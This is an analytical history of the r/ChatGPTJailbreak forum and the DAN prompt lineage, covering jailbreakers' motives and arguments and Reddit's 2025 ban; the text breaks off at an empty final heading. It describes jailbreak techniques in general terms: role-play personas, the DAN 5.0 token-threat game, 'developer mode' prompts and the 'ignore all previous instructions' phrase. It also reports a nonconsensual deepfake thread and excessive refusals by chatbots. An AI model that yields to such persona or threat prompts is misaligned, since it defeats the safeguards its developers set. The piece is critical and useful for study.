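# r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the chatbot jailbreaking culture that grew out of DAN

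## What was DAN, and how did a community form around it?

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a forum on Reddit, the discussion site, where people traded ways to make chatbots answer requests that their developers had trained them to turn down. It had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, as PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported at the time. Like every subreddit (a topic forum within Reddit), it had volunteer moderators who worked under the company's sitewide rules. Its name refers to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in late November 2022. The practice is slightly older than the forum. Its best-known product is a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which a student posted on a different subreddit, r/ChatGPT, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

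### Refusals and role play

ChatGPT answers most typed messages, or prompts, but refuses some. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that when asked how to pick a lock, ChatGPT replied that it could not help because lockpicking was illegal. The training, instructions and filters that produce such refusals are the chatbot's guardrails. In early 2023 they blocked trivial requests as well as dangerous ones. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that ChatGPT would not predict the winner of a college basketball tournament until he used a jailbreak, after which it picked Gonzaga.

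A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot to give an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Users borrowed the word from the iPhone, whose owners "jailbroke" it to install apps that Apple had not approved. But Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do Anything Now* that jailbreaking a chatbot, unlike jailbreaking a device, requires little knowledge of the system under attack. Jailbreakers write their prompts in ordinary prose, so anyone who could write a paragraph could join in.

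A a written prompt could be enough to get past ChatGPT's restrictions because of how the model was trained. A language model first learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, including text in the voices of villains and cranks. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT further on people's judgments of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that it would follow instructions and, on certain subjects, refuse them. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) cites a Time magazine investigation that found OpenAI had also paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it. This later training changes which answers are likely but does not erase what the model learned first. In Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a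 company that hosts AI models, said of DAN that safety measures developers add afterward are "inherently limited".

So the model has learned both to follow users' requests and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can favor one habit over the other. A direct question about lockpicking resembles the questions OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse. A request to play a rogue who knows about locks also resembles the many innocent requests for fiction that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to fulfill, which makes an answer more likely. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the early jailbreaks as handwritten attempts to exploit a model's instruction-following, often through role play. This explanation describes only a tendency, so it can't be used to predict which prompts will succeed.

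### From the first day to DAN 5.0

Users found the first workarounds on the day of ChatGPT's release. Most relied on pretense, such as asking for a scene from a play or a letter in a pirate's voice, or claiming that the chatbot was in a special test mode. Anthropic, a rival developer, had already seen its own chatbot's safeguards fail when testers asked it to play a malevolent character. Within days of the release, some users found that first-day prompts no longer worked, even when copied word for word. So before DAN appeared, users were already using role play and suspected that prompts were being patched. DAN added a named character that could be used for almost any question.

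DAN appeared on r/ChatGPT in mid-December 2022, in a post titled "DAN is my new friend" by a user called walkerspider. The Post, which interviewed him, gives his first name as Walker and his age as 22. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) adds that he was studying electrical engineering. He had heard of ChatGPT from a friend and started testing its limits almost at once. On Reddit he saw people getting the bot to imitate a computer terminal or to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". Others were building deliberately evil versions of it. Walker told Getahun that he meant his version to be neutral, a ChatGPT that ignored its restrictions, and that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing.

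Walker asked ChatGPT to play an AI without rules and to answer each question twice, once in its usual voice and once as DAN. The format suited screenshots because the refusal and the answer appeared side by side. When asked about Hitler, the usual voice replied that it had no opinions, while DAN offered thoughts that were "complex and multifaceted". DAN also blamed the CIA for the Kennedy assassination and predicted, to the minute, when AI would outgrow human control. His prompt expressly allowed unverified information, and much of the output was made up.

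*ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, instead credits a user called Seabout, who on December 15, 2022 posted what it describes as the first instructional guide to making a DAN. Most likely walkerspider wrote the prompt and Seabout wrote instructions for using it. The prompt in the Know Your Meme entry has the same opening as the one The Washington Post attributes to walkerspider, and its sample question, about the date and time, is the one in walkerspider's own screenshot. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* shows that screenshot, in which DAN gives the date as December 14, the day before Seabout's guide. The date is weak evidence on its own, since DAN was meant to make up such answers, but a blind guess would be unlikely to come so close. Getahun and the Post both interviewed walkerspider, and both treat him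 as the originator.

The prompt began to fail within days. ChatGPT refused some questions, including questions about covid-19, even while it played DAN, and reminders to stay in character did not help. Walker and other users suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps they had found, which was reasonable, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, though its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating the model every week. But ChatGPT can also answer the same prompt differently on two tries, and one early user had found that pressing the retry button often got past a refusal. A single failure might therefore be due to a patch or to chance. It was better evidence of a patch when a prompt stopped working for many people at about the same time.

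When the prompt stopped working, users reworded it until it worked again, and they numbered the versions like software releases. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0, by a user called AfSchool, to December 16, one day after Seabout's guide. DAN 2.5, by sinwarrior, followed as users realized that certain words in the prompt tended to bring the refusals back. DAN 3.0, which Getahun attributes to David Blunk, came out on January 9, 2023. The wording grew harsher toward the chatbot with each version. By February, Walker told the Post, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough.

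DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on February 4, was the version that made the character known outside Reddit. One tweet about it drew almost 7,300 likes in a day. Vice reported that by February 7 Reddit users had posted a DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN", or SAM, and that OpenAI seemed to have added new filters.

### Why an empty threat changed the answers

DAN 5.0 kept the role play and added a game. The character starts with 35 tokens, which are points in the game and unrelated to the tokens into which language models divide text. It reportedly loses 4 tokens for each refusal and ceases to exist when it runs out, which would happen at the ninth refusal. No mechanism inside ChatGPT enforced these rules. The score existed only as text in the conversation, and the user could announce a loss at any time. The user also couldn't carry out the threat, because nobody can switch ChatGPT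 off from a chat window.

SessionGloomy and many others nonetheless reported that it worked. The Post asked Luis Ceze, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, to explain why, and he said that such models "aren't thinking". They predict, word by word, what is most likely to come next. On this view, ChatGPT can produce frightened text without feeling fear. In many stories, a character threatened with death gives in, so a similar threat in a conversation makes giving in a more likely continuation.

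Ceze described next-word prediction as a very complex "lookup of words", which suggests a stored table. The model actually computes a probability for each possible next word from the conversation so far, and training on human feedback has shifted those probabilities. This takes the mystery out of the episode, but a refusal is also a string of probable words. Next-word prediction is therefore equally consistent with a chatbot that gives in and one that holds out, and it doesn't let anyone predict which a user will meet. The token game has no bearing on the larger question of whether the models think.

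Journalists who tried DAN in February 2023 had mixed results. In Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego*, ChatGPT refused to answer a question about making crack cocaine, even with the DAN 5.0 prompt. The reporter told it that it had lost four tokens, leaving 31, and it then answered. It also refused a question about smuggling cocaine into Europe, and further deductions did not change that. Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, easily got ChatGPT to play DAN and once got it to write as though afraid, but could not get it to help him steal candy from a gas station. He estimated that two Reddit comments reported failure for every one that reported success. When Vice tried DAN, ChatGPT also accepted the role but declined requests "even as DAN".

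None of these trials had a control. Business Insider does not report asking the first cocaine question again without mentioning tokens, so simply asking a second time may have contributed to the result credited to the threat. It is fair to conclude that the token game sometimes got ChatGPT to answer a question it would otherwise have refused, perhaps when it was already close to answering, and that many users remembered those times.

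### From one post to a forum

Users had reason to compare notes because a prompt might work only some of the time, and perhaps only for a few weeks. By early February 2023, the regulars of r/ChatGPT were doing so on a large scale. *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, an issue of the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day, called the effort "one big crowdsourced project". Members upvoted the posts they liked, pushing them toward the top, where the next person to rewrite DAN would find them. But according to Garbage Day, users became convinced that OpenAI staff were watching the subreddit and patching each jailbreak as it rose in the rankings.

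Newcomers could see from the version numbers which prompt was the latest, and the numbers also placed each author in a succession of DAN makers. This appealed to SessionGloomy, who told Getahun that he had wanted to see how popular his post would get "in comparison to the other DAN makers posts". In Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he describes a later version, DAN Heavy, as partly a way to "join the leagues" of DAN creators.

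DAN's structure also let strangers with quite different questions share one text. Piet and colleagues divide a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, which gets around the guardrails, and a payload, which is the request itself. DAN was only an exploit, so users could add any question and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Researchers call this kind of technique a universal jailbreak, as opposed to one that serves a single request or a few. Because the reusable part was text, people could copy and edit it, and they were soon collecting it.

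r/ChatGPT had a "Jailbreak hub" post for the purpose. The best-known collection stood outside Reddit. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, opened a website called Jailbreak Chat early in 2023, and stocked it with prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums along with some of his own. Metz reports that he also started a newsletter, *The Prompt Report*, which by his account had several thousand followers within about two months. Visitors could submit jailbreaks, which went up after brief vetting, and logged-in users voted each one up or down according to whether it worked. They could change a vote later. A prompt that stopped working could therefore sink, and the ranking served as a rough running record of what still got through.

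DAN did not stay at the top of the rankings on Jailbreak Chat, which lasted until 2024. On June 9, 2023, the site's leading prompt was built around an imaginary "developer mode". Piet and colleagues, who reconstructed the rankings from archived copies of the site, also trained a detector on the jailbreaks from the first month of their dataset and did not update it. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, which gives some idea of how much jailbreaks changed over the year.

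Meanwhile, jailbreaking was spreading to communities devoted solely to it. Digital Trends mentions a separate subreddit called ChatGPTDAN. Other users gathered on Discord, a chat service whose groups are harder for outsiders to see into. By the end of April 2023, Shen and colleagues had found more jailbreak prompts in six Discord groups (295) than in three subreddits (205). Nobody seems to have organized a move away from r/ChatGPT, which was still the largest single source on Reddit, but jailbreaks were a tiny part of the discussion there. The researchers extracted 108 jailbreak prompts from its 79,436 posts, compared with 73 from 456 posts on the new r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

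r/ChatGPTJailbreak probably opened in February 2023 or shortly before, though no reliable source gives the exact date. The earliest prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from it date from that February, the month of DAN 5.0, and they write that it attracted 12,800 members in its first six months. It was already among the top 5% of subreddits by size, and its membership had grown roughly eighteenfold by the time Reddit closed it.

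## What do jailbreakers believe, and do their arguments hold?

The jailbreakers who explained themselves to reporters gave reasons ranging from boredom to the liberation of machines, but little ties them to r/ChatGPTJailbreak. In 2023 Pero interviewed SessionGloomy, the Reddit user behind DAN 5.0, and Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India who frequented r/ChatGPT. Alex Albert, whom Metz interviewed that spring, ran his own website. The most prominent jailbreaker of the following years goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator, posts on X, and was still announcing jailbreaks in 2026. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, which interviewed Pliny in May 2024, Pliny also started a Discord group called BASI PROMPT1NG. None of the three articles mentions r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so the interviews are evidence of what some well-known jailbreakers thought but not of what the forum's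 members believe.

### A pastime with reasons attached

Most of these jailbreakers said first that they enjoyed it. SessionGloomy called jailbreaking "almost like a hobby", Pandey said he wanted to see what would happen, and Albert compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz she saw "playful hacker behavior" in a tradition going back to the phone phreaks, who began manipulating telephone systems in the 1950s. She added that people could put the same skills to less playful uses. Pliny gave a more combative motive, an intense dislike of being told no, and said each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over the companies' money and researchers.

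The evidence on motives is better for ordinary users than for enthusiasts. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, a sample close to representative by age, gender and ethnicity. They invited those who used a chatbot at least once a week to a longer survey, and had 906 usable responses after removing careless and hurried ones. Because people may jailbreak without knowing the word, they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and then whether the person had tried to get the refused answer anyway. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 had tried to get past it, which is about two-thirds of that group and about a quarter of all 906 respondents. (The paper also gives a figure of 28%, which fits only the 834 people it counts in the question about refusals.)

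Respondents could give more than one motive. Slightly more than half of the 231 who had tried jailbreaking named each of these: entertainment (13.4% of all 906 respondents), exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries (14.2%), and getting specific information (13.2%).

The survey can't show how many people object to refusals on principle, since Grosse and Ebert did not list that as a motive. Respondents could write in their own reasons, but only two did, and both objected to a particular refusal. One was writing a book that included a gory scene, and the other thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The survey also defines jailbreaking so broadly that someone who once reworded a question counts the same as someone who spends evenings perfecting a character like DAN. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these people better than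 "jailbreaking". Regulars of a jailbreaking forum might well have answered differently.

### Is a refusal censorship?

SessionGloomy told Pero that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI". The obvious reply is that OpenAI is limiting its own product. A refusal does not remove anything the user has written or stop them from looking in a library or asking another chatbot. On this view, a developer has the right to choose what its chatbot will write, just as a magazine can decline to print a story without silencing its author.

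The complaint is stronger if it rests on scale. When very many people rely on a few chatbots to answer their questions, the developers' choices affect what those people can easily find out, even though no government is involved. OpenAI accepts much of this premise. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which introduced a new version of the document describing how its models should behave, said that AI tools were increasingly shaping public discourse. It adopted "intellectual freedom" as a principle and held that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model does not cause significant harm. A year later, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compared AI to basic internet infrastructure. OpenAI can't describe its product in those terms and also defend every refusal as a private editorial choice.

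OpenAI sets a few hard rules that no user can change and a larger set of defaults that users can change. By default, for example, the model should not be abusive, but it should generally write a comic insult if a user asks for one. It should not help anyone make a bomb, however the request is worded. This answers part of the objection, but OpenAI still decides which rules are hard.

"Censorship" is therefore a poor word for refusing to explain how to build a bomb, though it is more reasonable when a chatbot refuses to discuss a lawful subject. SessionGloomy seems to allow for this difference. He called the restrictions "needless", which implies that others might be needed. He also told Pero that the real risk would come when someone jailbroke a more capable model, such as the then unreleased GPT-5, which suggests he thought some restrictions were justified.

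Pliny comes closer to demanding no limits. Pliny told VentureBeat that guardrails and content filters were "relatively fruitless" and that it would most likely be better to remove the "chains". The reasons included transparency, freedom of information, and the possibility that removing them might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny offered no evidence for the last reason, which depends on AI systems becoming sentient and holding past restrictions against people.

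### Needless refusals and the missing adult mode

Many complaints about refusals don't depend on a theory of liberation. Pliny listed humor, songs, and medical and financial analysis among the benefits of jailbreaks. A person could want all of these from a chatbot and still want it to refuse to help with a chemical weapon.

OpenAI agrees that some refusals are mistakes. In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of answers that break its rules by being too cautious. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a list of ethical questions to consider first. In another, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for and gets a flat refusal. The company conceded in 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow the document. A user who gets such a refusal can therefore argue that it breaks OpenAI's own rules.

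Medical questions are less simple. After Pliny's jailbreak of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, ChatGPT would try to diagnose a patient from an uploaded X-ray. A refusal may protect the user from a wrong answer, and a jailbreak removes the refusal without making the diagnosis more accurate.

OpenAI has moved toward the jailbreakers' position on adult content but has not fully adopted it. In February 2025 it relaxed its rules on sexual and violent material, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism". The new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Fortune (2025). That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people criticized the plan, he made the same case for adult freedom that jailbreakers make, replying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam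 Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

The feature, known as adult mode, was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics feared it would encourage unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and expose minors to sexual content. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September, when the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the existing limits still applied.

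Two sets of OpenAI rules apply to sexual content, which helps explain users' confusion. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, covers what people may do with OpenAI's services. It prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualization of minors, but contains no general ban on consensual adult material. The Model Spec covers what the model should write, and the October 2025 version allowed erotica only in specific contexts, such as educational, medical or historical ones. An adult who asks for an explicit story may therefore break no usage rule and still get a refusal.

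A user complained of this gap on OpenAI's forum in a thread titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The poster had asked ChatGPT about the promised change, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again. A chatbot is a poor source on its developer's plans, but the frustration is easy to understand, since Altman had publicly promised the opposite. In the thread's title, the poster also asked for an "age-verified" adult mode, a different limit that would keep children out. OpenAI had already accepted that principle. In December 2025 the company published *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, which added rules for users aged 13 to 17. By default, OpenAI also makes ChatGPT more cautious about sexual, romantic and violent role play on teenagers' accounts.

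### When the request involves someone else

The argument from adult freedom is strongest for private fiction, where the reader is the person most affected and has chosen to read it. OpenAI may still worry about readers who grow attached to a chatbot, but an adult can reasonably answer that they should weigh that risk themselves.

That answer doesn't work when the request involves another person. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had it "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The people in the pictures had not consented, and it makes no difference to them whether the user was an adult or paid for the service. The same objection applies to the deepfake thread on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and to some requests for text. For example, the Model Spec rules out giving a user a mayor's personal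 cell phone number, or writing a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to change his politics.

VentureBeat asked Pliny about the problem, citing deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that users had made with a jailbroken Microsoft image generator. Pliny responded by asking whether the prompter, the model's maker or the model is responsible for such an image. That is a fair question about blame, but Swift had not consented to the images, whoever was responsible. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for responsible AI at Penn State University, told Pero that OpenAI has the duty to keep users safe. He compared the company to a highway authority, which must still police the road after it has posted a speed limit. By that comparison, users who break the company's rules are still at fault.

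Requests for dangerous information are harder to judge because the harm depends on what the user does later. Pandey thought it acceptable to ask how to make a bomb out of curiosity, but trailed off when Pero pressed him about people who would actually build and use one. Both kinds of people may send ChatGPT the same words, so OpenAI has to choose one response for everyone who might send them. It compromises by allowing general knowledge and withholding working instructions. For example, the model may describe methamphetamine and its dangers but may not give a recipe with quantities and temperatures. A curious reader loses little under that rule, but someone who wants to make the drug doesn't get the instructions they need. Some useful information still reaches the wrong people. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could learn from the shopkeeper's list of shoplifting methods, and treats that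 as misuse by a person rather than a fault in the model.

### Does a jailbreak reveal the real model?

Some users object that guardrails make a chatbot less truthful. On OpenAI's forum, a game developer called Malric, who does not claim to be a typical jailbreaker, writes that moderation "creates both dishonesty and bias". Malric's evidence is that answers seem worse on moderated subjects than in mathematics, which moderation hardly touches. But mathematical answers are also much easier to check, so developers can train a model toward correct proofs more readily than toward correct opinions on contested subjects. A gap in quality would probably exist even without moderation.

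Malric has a point about dishonesty. In one of the Model Spec's examples of a faulty answer, a user asks about legal insider trading, meaning trades that company insiders make and report according to the rules. The chatbot refuses, saying that insider trading is illegal. OpenAI made up the exchange as an illustration, but it shows how excessive caution can lead to a false statement. One evasive reply can't settle whether a chatbot is politically slanted. That would take different evidence, such as a comparison of its answers to many matched questions about opposing parties.

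DAN was a poor way to make ChatGPT more honest. In the prompt for a later version, DAN Heavy, SessionGloomy asked ChatGPT to play a character without "moral or ethical bias" and to make up information where it would normally decline. A user could get fewer refusals this way, but would also get more made-up answers. Pero reports that when DAN Heavy posed as a Russian hacker, it produced nonsense that looked like malware.

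The same prompt described DAN as having "broken free of the typical confines of AI", and Pliny speaks of "liberating" a model. Both phrases suggest that the model has a truer self underneath the rules. This idea has some merit when applied to knowledge, because a jailbreak that produces accurate information proves that the model could already have given it. Pliny's stated hope of spreading awareness of AI's "true capabilities" is reasonable in this sense.

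Getting an answer from a jailbreak character doesn't show that the character is the real ChatGPT. If a single hidden personality lay beneath the guardrails, different jailbreaks should keep uncovering it. Instead, early users got neutral, evil and teenage characters. Pero describes another kind of prompt that gave the chatbot an invented disorder and led it to answer with the opposite emotion. In each case, users got roughly the character they had described.

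The polite assistant is also a product of training, so there is no special reason to consider it the model's natural self. It differs from DAN mainly in being the default, while DAN lasts only as long as the prompt works. Albert thought a jailbroken ChatGPT imitated Ernest Hemingway's concise style better than the ordinary version did. That is one reader's impression. Guardrails could plausibly affect style as well as content, but a better imitation of Hemingway would not be evidence of a hidden self.

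### Does publishing a jailbreak help the public?

Pliny called public jailbreaking "a public service" and said that jailbreakers were in a way doing the companies' job for them. Albert had raised similar themes in 2023 on The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast. The notes for his episode include the headings "Content filters are a band-aid" and "AI models require scrutiny". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the idea some support that year when he wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission.

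Public jailbreaks have helped some defenders. Shen and colleagues and Piet and colleagues studied jailbreaks that users had posted publicly, and neither group could have done so if users had only reported them privately to OpenAI. Publicity also puts pressure on a company that might ignore a private warning.

But publication helps attackers too, and often sooner. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak at 2:29 p.m. OpenAI had no chance to fix the weakness first. Until it did, VentureBeat notes, anyone could copy and paste the text, so people with bad intentions needed no skill to exploit it. Well before then, the security firm Check Point, cited by Pero, had found would-be criminals using a fairly simple script to get around OpenAI's moderation and create phishing scams and malware.

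Pliny also told VentureBeat that, as far as Pliny knew, nobody had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words were usually enough to get one working again. If so, this weakens the claim that publishing jailbreaks lets companies repair flaws before they get out of hand, because attackers would still have a usable method after a partial fix. Pliny could answer that the public needs to know about the failure to patch them. But a demonstration could show that without revealing the full prompt, which could be sent to the company privately.

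*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) defends a different kind of public jailbreaking, in which social media users who suspect that an account spreading propaganda is a bot publicly tell it to drop its instructions and do something silly. In one example, an unverified screenshot shows an account that had been posting Russian propaganda replying with a cupcake recipe. Day and colleagues warn that a bot able to resist the trick could pass for human. Still, a wrong guess leads to little more than a confused reply, and nobody gains dangerous information. The argument does not apply to publishing prompts that unlock whatever a chatbot refuses.

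The harm from publishing those prompts depends largely on what they unlock. Publishing a jailbreak that produces only rude song lyrics does little harm, even if the fix is slow. The case for telling the developer first is much stronger when a jailbreak produces usable weapons instructions, which could do serious damage in the hours before a patch. OpenAI's current usage policies don't make this distinction. They forbid both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", so a jailbreaker who acts without permission breaks the rules whether the aim is to warn the public or to have fun.

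## How was r/ChatGPTJailbreak run, and why did Reddit ban it?

r/ChatGPTJailbreak began as a small forum among much larger ones. In the 2023 figures that Shen and colleagues give, it had about 13,500 members, while r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a subreddit for prompts of every kind, had 97,500 and r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million. Most of its growth came later, at an average of between 7,000 and 8,000 members a month until December 2025. A member is only someone who has subscribed, however, so these figures don't show how many people wrote posts or tried the prompts.

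### What members posted, and what is known of the rules

Members often posted their prompts in a standard layout, such as a table, so Shen and colleagues could extract them with a program and then check them by hand. By the end of April 2023 they had found about one such prompt for every six posts. Some of the remaining posts may have held prompts in another layout. Others were presumably questions, complaints and reports of prompts that no longer worked, which would be common in a forum about unreliable prompts.

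Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak also discussed jailbreaks for Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, according to *Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow*, a blog post from Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. The post recommends the forum to "enthusiasts and researchers alike".

Much less is known about how the moderators ran the forum. Reddit has replaced it with a ban notice, so its rules and its moderators' announcements are no longer public, and press accounts of the ban don't describe them. It is unclear which requests the moderators forbade, how quickly they removed posts, or whether they treated jailbreaks for fiction differently from jailbreaks for weapons. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece on a technology blog, claims that open discussion let members challenge bad ideas and "call out nonsense".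 That is plausible for a forum with public comments, but the piece gives no example.

### The ban

PiunikaWeb reported the ban on December 18, 2025, within hours of the forum's disappearance. The notice that replaced it said only that the community had violated Rule 8 of Reddit's sitewide rules, without identifying a post, user or kind of conduct. According to PiunikaWeb, this rule usually covers "interfering with the normal use of Reddit".

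The report that Reddit gave no warning comes from a user on X cited by PiunikaWeb. Ordinary members evidently did not expect the ban. But Reddit's administrators would probably have sent any warning to the moderators, and the article does not quote any moderators, so it is unclear whether Reddit complained to them privately beforehand.

A rule against interfering with a website most naturally applies to acts like overloading it or breaking its features, but it doesn't obviously cover trading prompts that make another company's chatbot misbehave. Because the rule seemed a poor fit and the ban notice gave little detail, members came up with their own explanations.

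### The altered photograph

The best-documented possible reason for the ban is a thread in which users discussed making sexualized images with Gemini. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025), an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, summarizes WIRED's reporting on the thread. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove her clothes and put her in a bikini. Another user replied with an AI-generated image of her in a bikini. Reddit's safety team removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted the company.

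A Reddit spokesperson said that the site's rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question", and that Reddit had banned the subreddit where the discussion took place. Mwende does not name the subreddit, but it was probably r/ChatGPTJailbreak, since it was a forum for trading ways around a chatbot's limits and Reddit had banned it by December 24, 2025.

If it is the same forum, the ban probably came after the journalists' message, since Reddit's staff would hardly have needed to take down one request and one picture in a forum they had already closed. That timing makes the thread a plausible cause of the ban, but Reddit could have had the forum under review for some other reason. The spokesperson, as Mwende reports the statement, did not say that the thread had led to the ban.

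The larger problem with this explanation is that the notice cited Rule 8, while Reddit prohibits nonconsensual intimate media under a separate rule. If the administrators had closed the forum over deepfakes, they could have cited that rule, which fitted exactly and would have been easier to defend in public. The thread may have led them to look through the forum and object to something broader, or they may have chosen Rule 8 as a catch-all. Nothing Reddit has said publicly favors either possibility.

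If the thread was on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it is some evidence of how the subreddit was moderated. The subreddit had become a hub for exchanging techniques, and the request was still up when journalists found it. The moderators had either missed it or let it stand, with the same result for the woman in the photograph. One thread among many thousands of posts can't show whether moderators more often missed such requests or allowed them.

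People also didn't need the forum to commit this kind of abuse. Mwende reports that in WIRED's limited tests, basic prompts in plain English were enough to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. The thread's title called the process "so easy". A ban could remove the place where users requested and displayed such pictures, but it could do little to make them harder to create.

### Interference with Reddit

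Some users took the wording of Rule 8 more literally. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that jailbreak prompts might disrupt Reddit's agreements to share data with companies such as OpenAI. It does not explain how, but RoboRhythms suggests a mechanism, known as prompt injection. Language models take in public web pages in bulk, and a model might treat text written to manipulate it as an instruction. Reddit's posts would then be less reliable for the companies that pay for them.

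This may explain the ban, but there are reasons to doubt it. Members had been posting jailbreaks on Reddit since December 2022, and any company that had already copied those posts would still have them after the forum closed. Jailbreaks had also appeared on r/ChatGPT, which Reddit did not ban. A company worried about manipulative text could filter its own data without asking Reddit to delete anything. No one has produced a complaint from a data customer or a statement from Reddit linking the ban to these agreements.

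### Pressure from AI companies

RoboRhythms goes further and presents the ban as a deliberate message. It argues that a forum that had operated openly for years would not vanish overnight by coincidence, and that AI companies benefit when the public cannot see how fragile their guardrails are. The second point gives the companies a motive, but the piece offers no evidence that any of them contacted Reddit.

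Reddit's long tolerance of the subreddit is also weak evidence, because Reddit has closed large and notorious forums before. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) studied one of them, r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in 2015. Reddit had just introduced an anti-harassment policy, which explains the timing of that ban. It does not seem to have announced a comparable change before closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so members had reason to be puzzled, even if their favored explanation lacks support.

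The blog post also cites Reddit's transparency report for 2024, according to which Reddit took the vast majority of its actions against whole subreddits under its own content policy, not at the request of governments. RoboRhythms concludes that the jailbreak ban "fits squarely inside that pattern", which is hard to reconcile with its opening claim that the ban was anything but routine. The statistic also can't show whether an AI company pressured Reddit, because a company's private request would not appear in a count of government requests.

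PiunikaWeb described "what looks like a coordinated effort" by major platforms, citing the Reddit ban, the removal of repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a change to X's terms of service. The change at X is the easiest to check. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated December 16, announced terms that would take effect on January 15, 2026. It says that users are responsible for the prompts they write and the outputs they obtain on X, and that the company has added "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services".

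X's terms mentioned jailbreaking, although its announcement of them did not. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a clause that counts attempts to bypass the platform's controls as misuse, including through "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering, or injection". The comparable list in X's 2024 terms did not include this wording. PiunikaWeb, which credits Pliny the Liberator with spotting the clause, says users who break it could lose their accounts.

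Within about two days, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak under a rule about interference, and X announced new prohibitions on interference that covered jailbreaking. The shared word may mean that platforms have started to think of jailbreaking as an attack on a service. But X offers its users the chatbot Grok, so a person who jailbreaks Grok there is tampering with X's own product, while a person who posts a ChatGPT prompt on Reddit is not tampering with Reddit in the same way. X also gave ordinary reasons for revising its terms, such as new legal requirements, and the same update changed its rules on lawsuits and age checks. Because the companies had separate reasons to act, the timing is poor evidence that they coordinated.

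X has since issued another version of its terms, effective October 9, 2026, according to *X Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of such documents. Its summary does not mention jailbreaking, but it covers only part of the 83-provision document, so the clause may well remain.

### Where the members went

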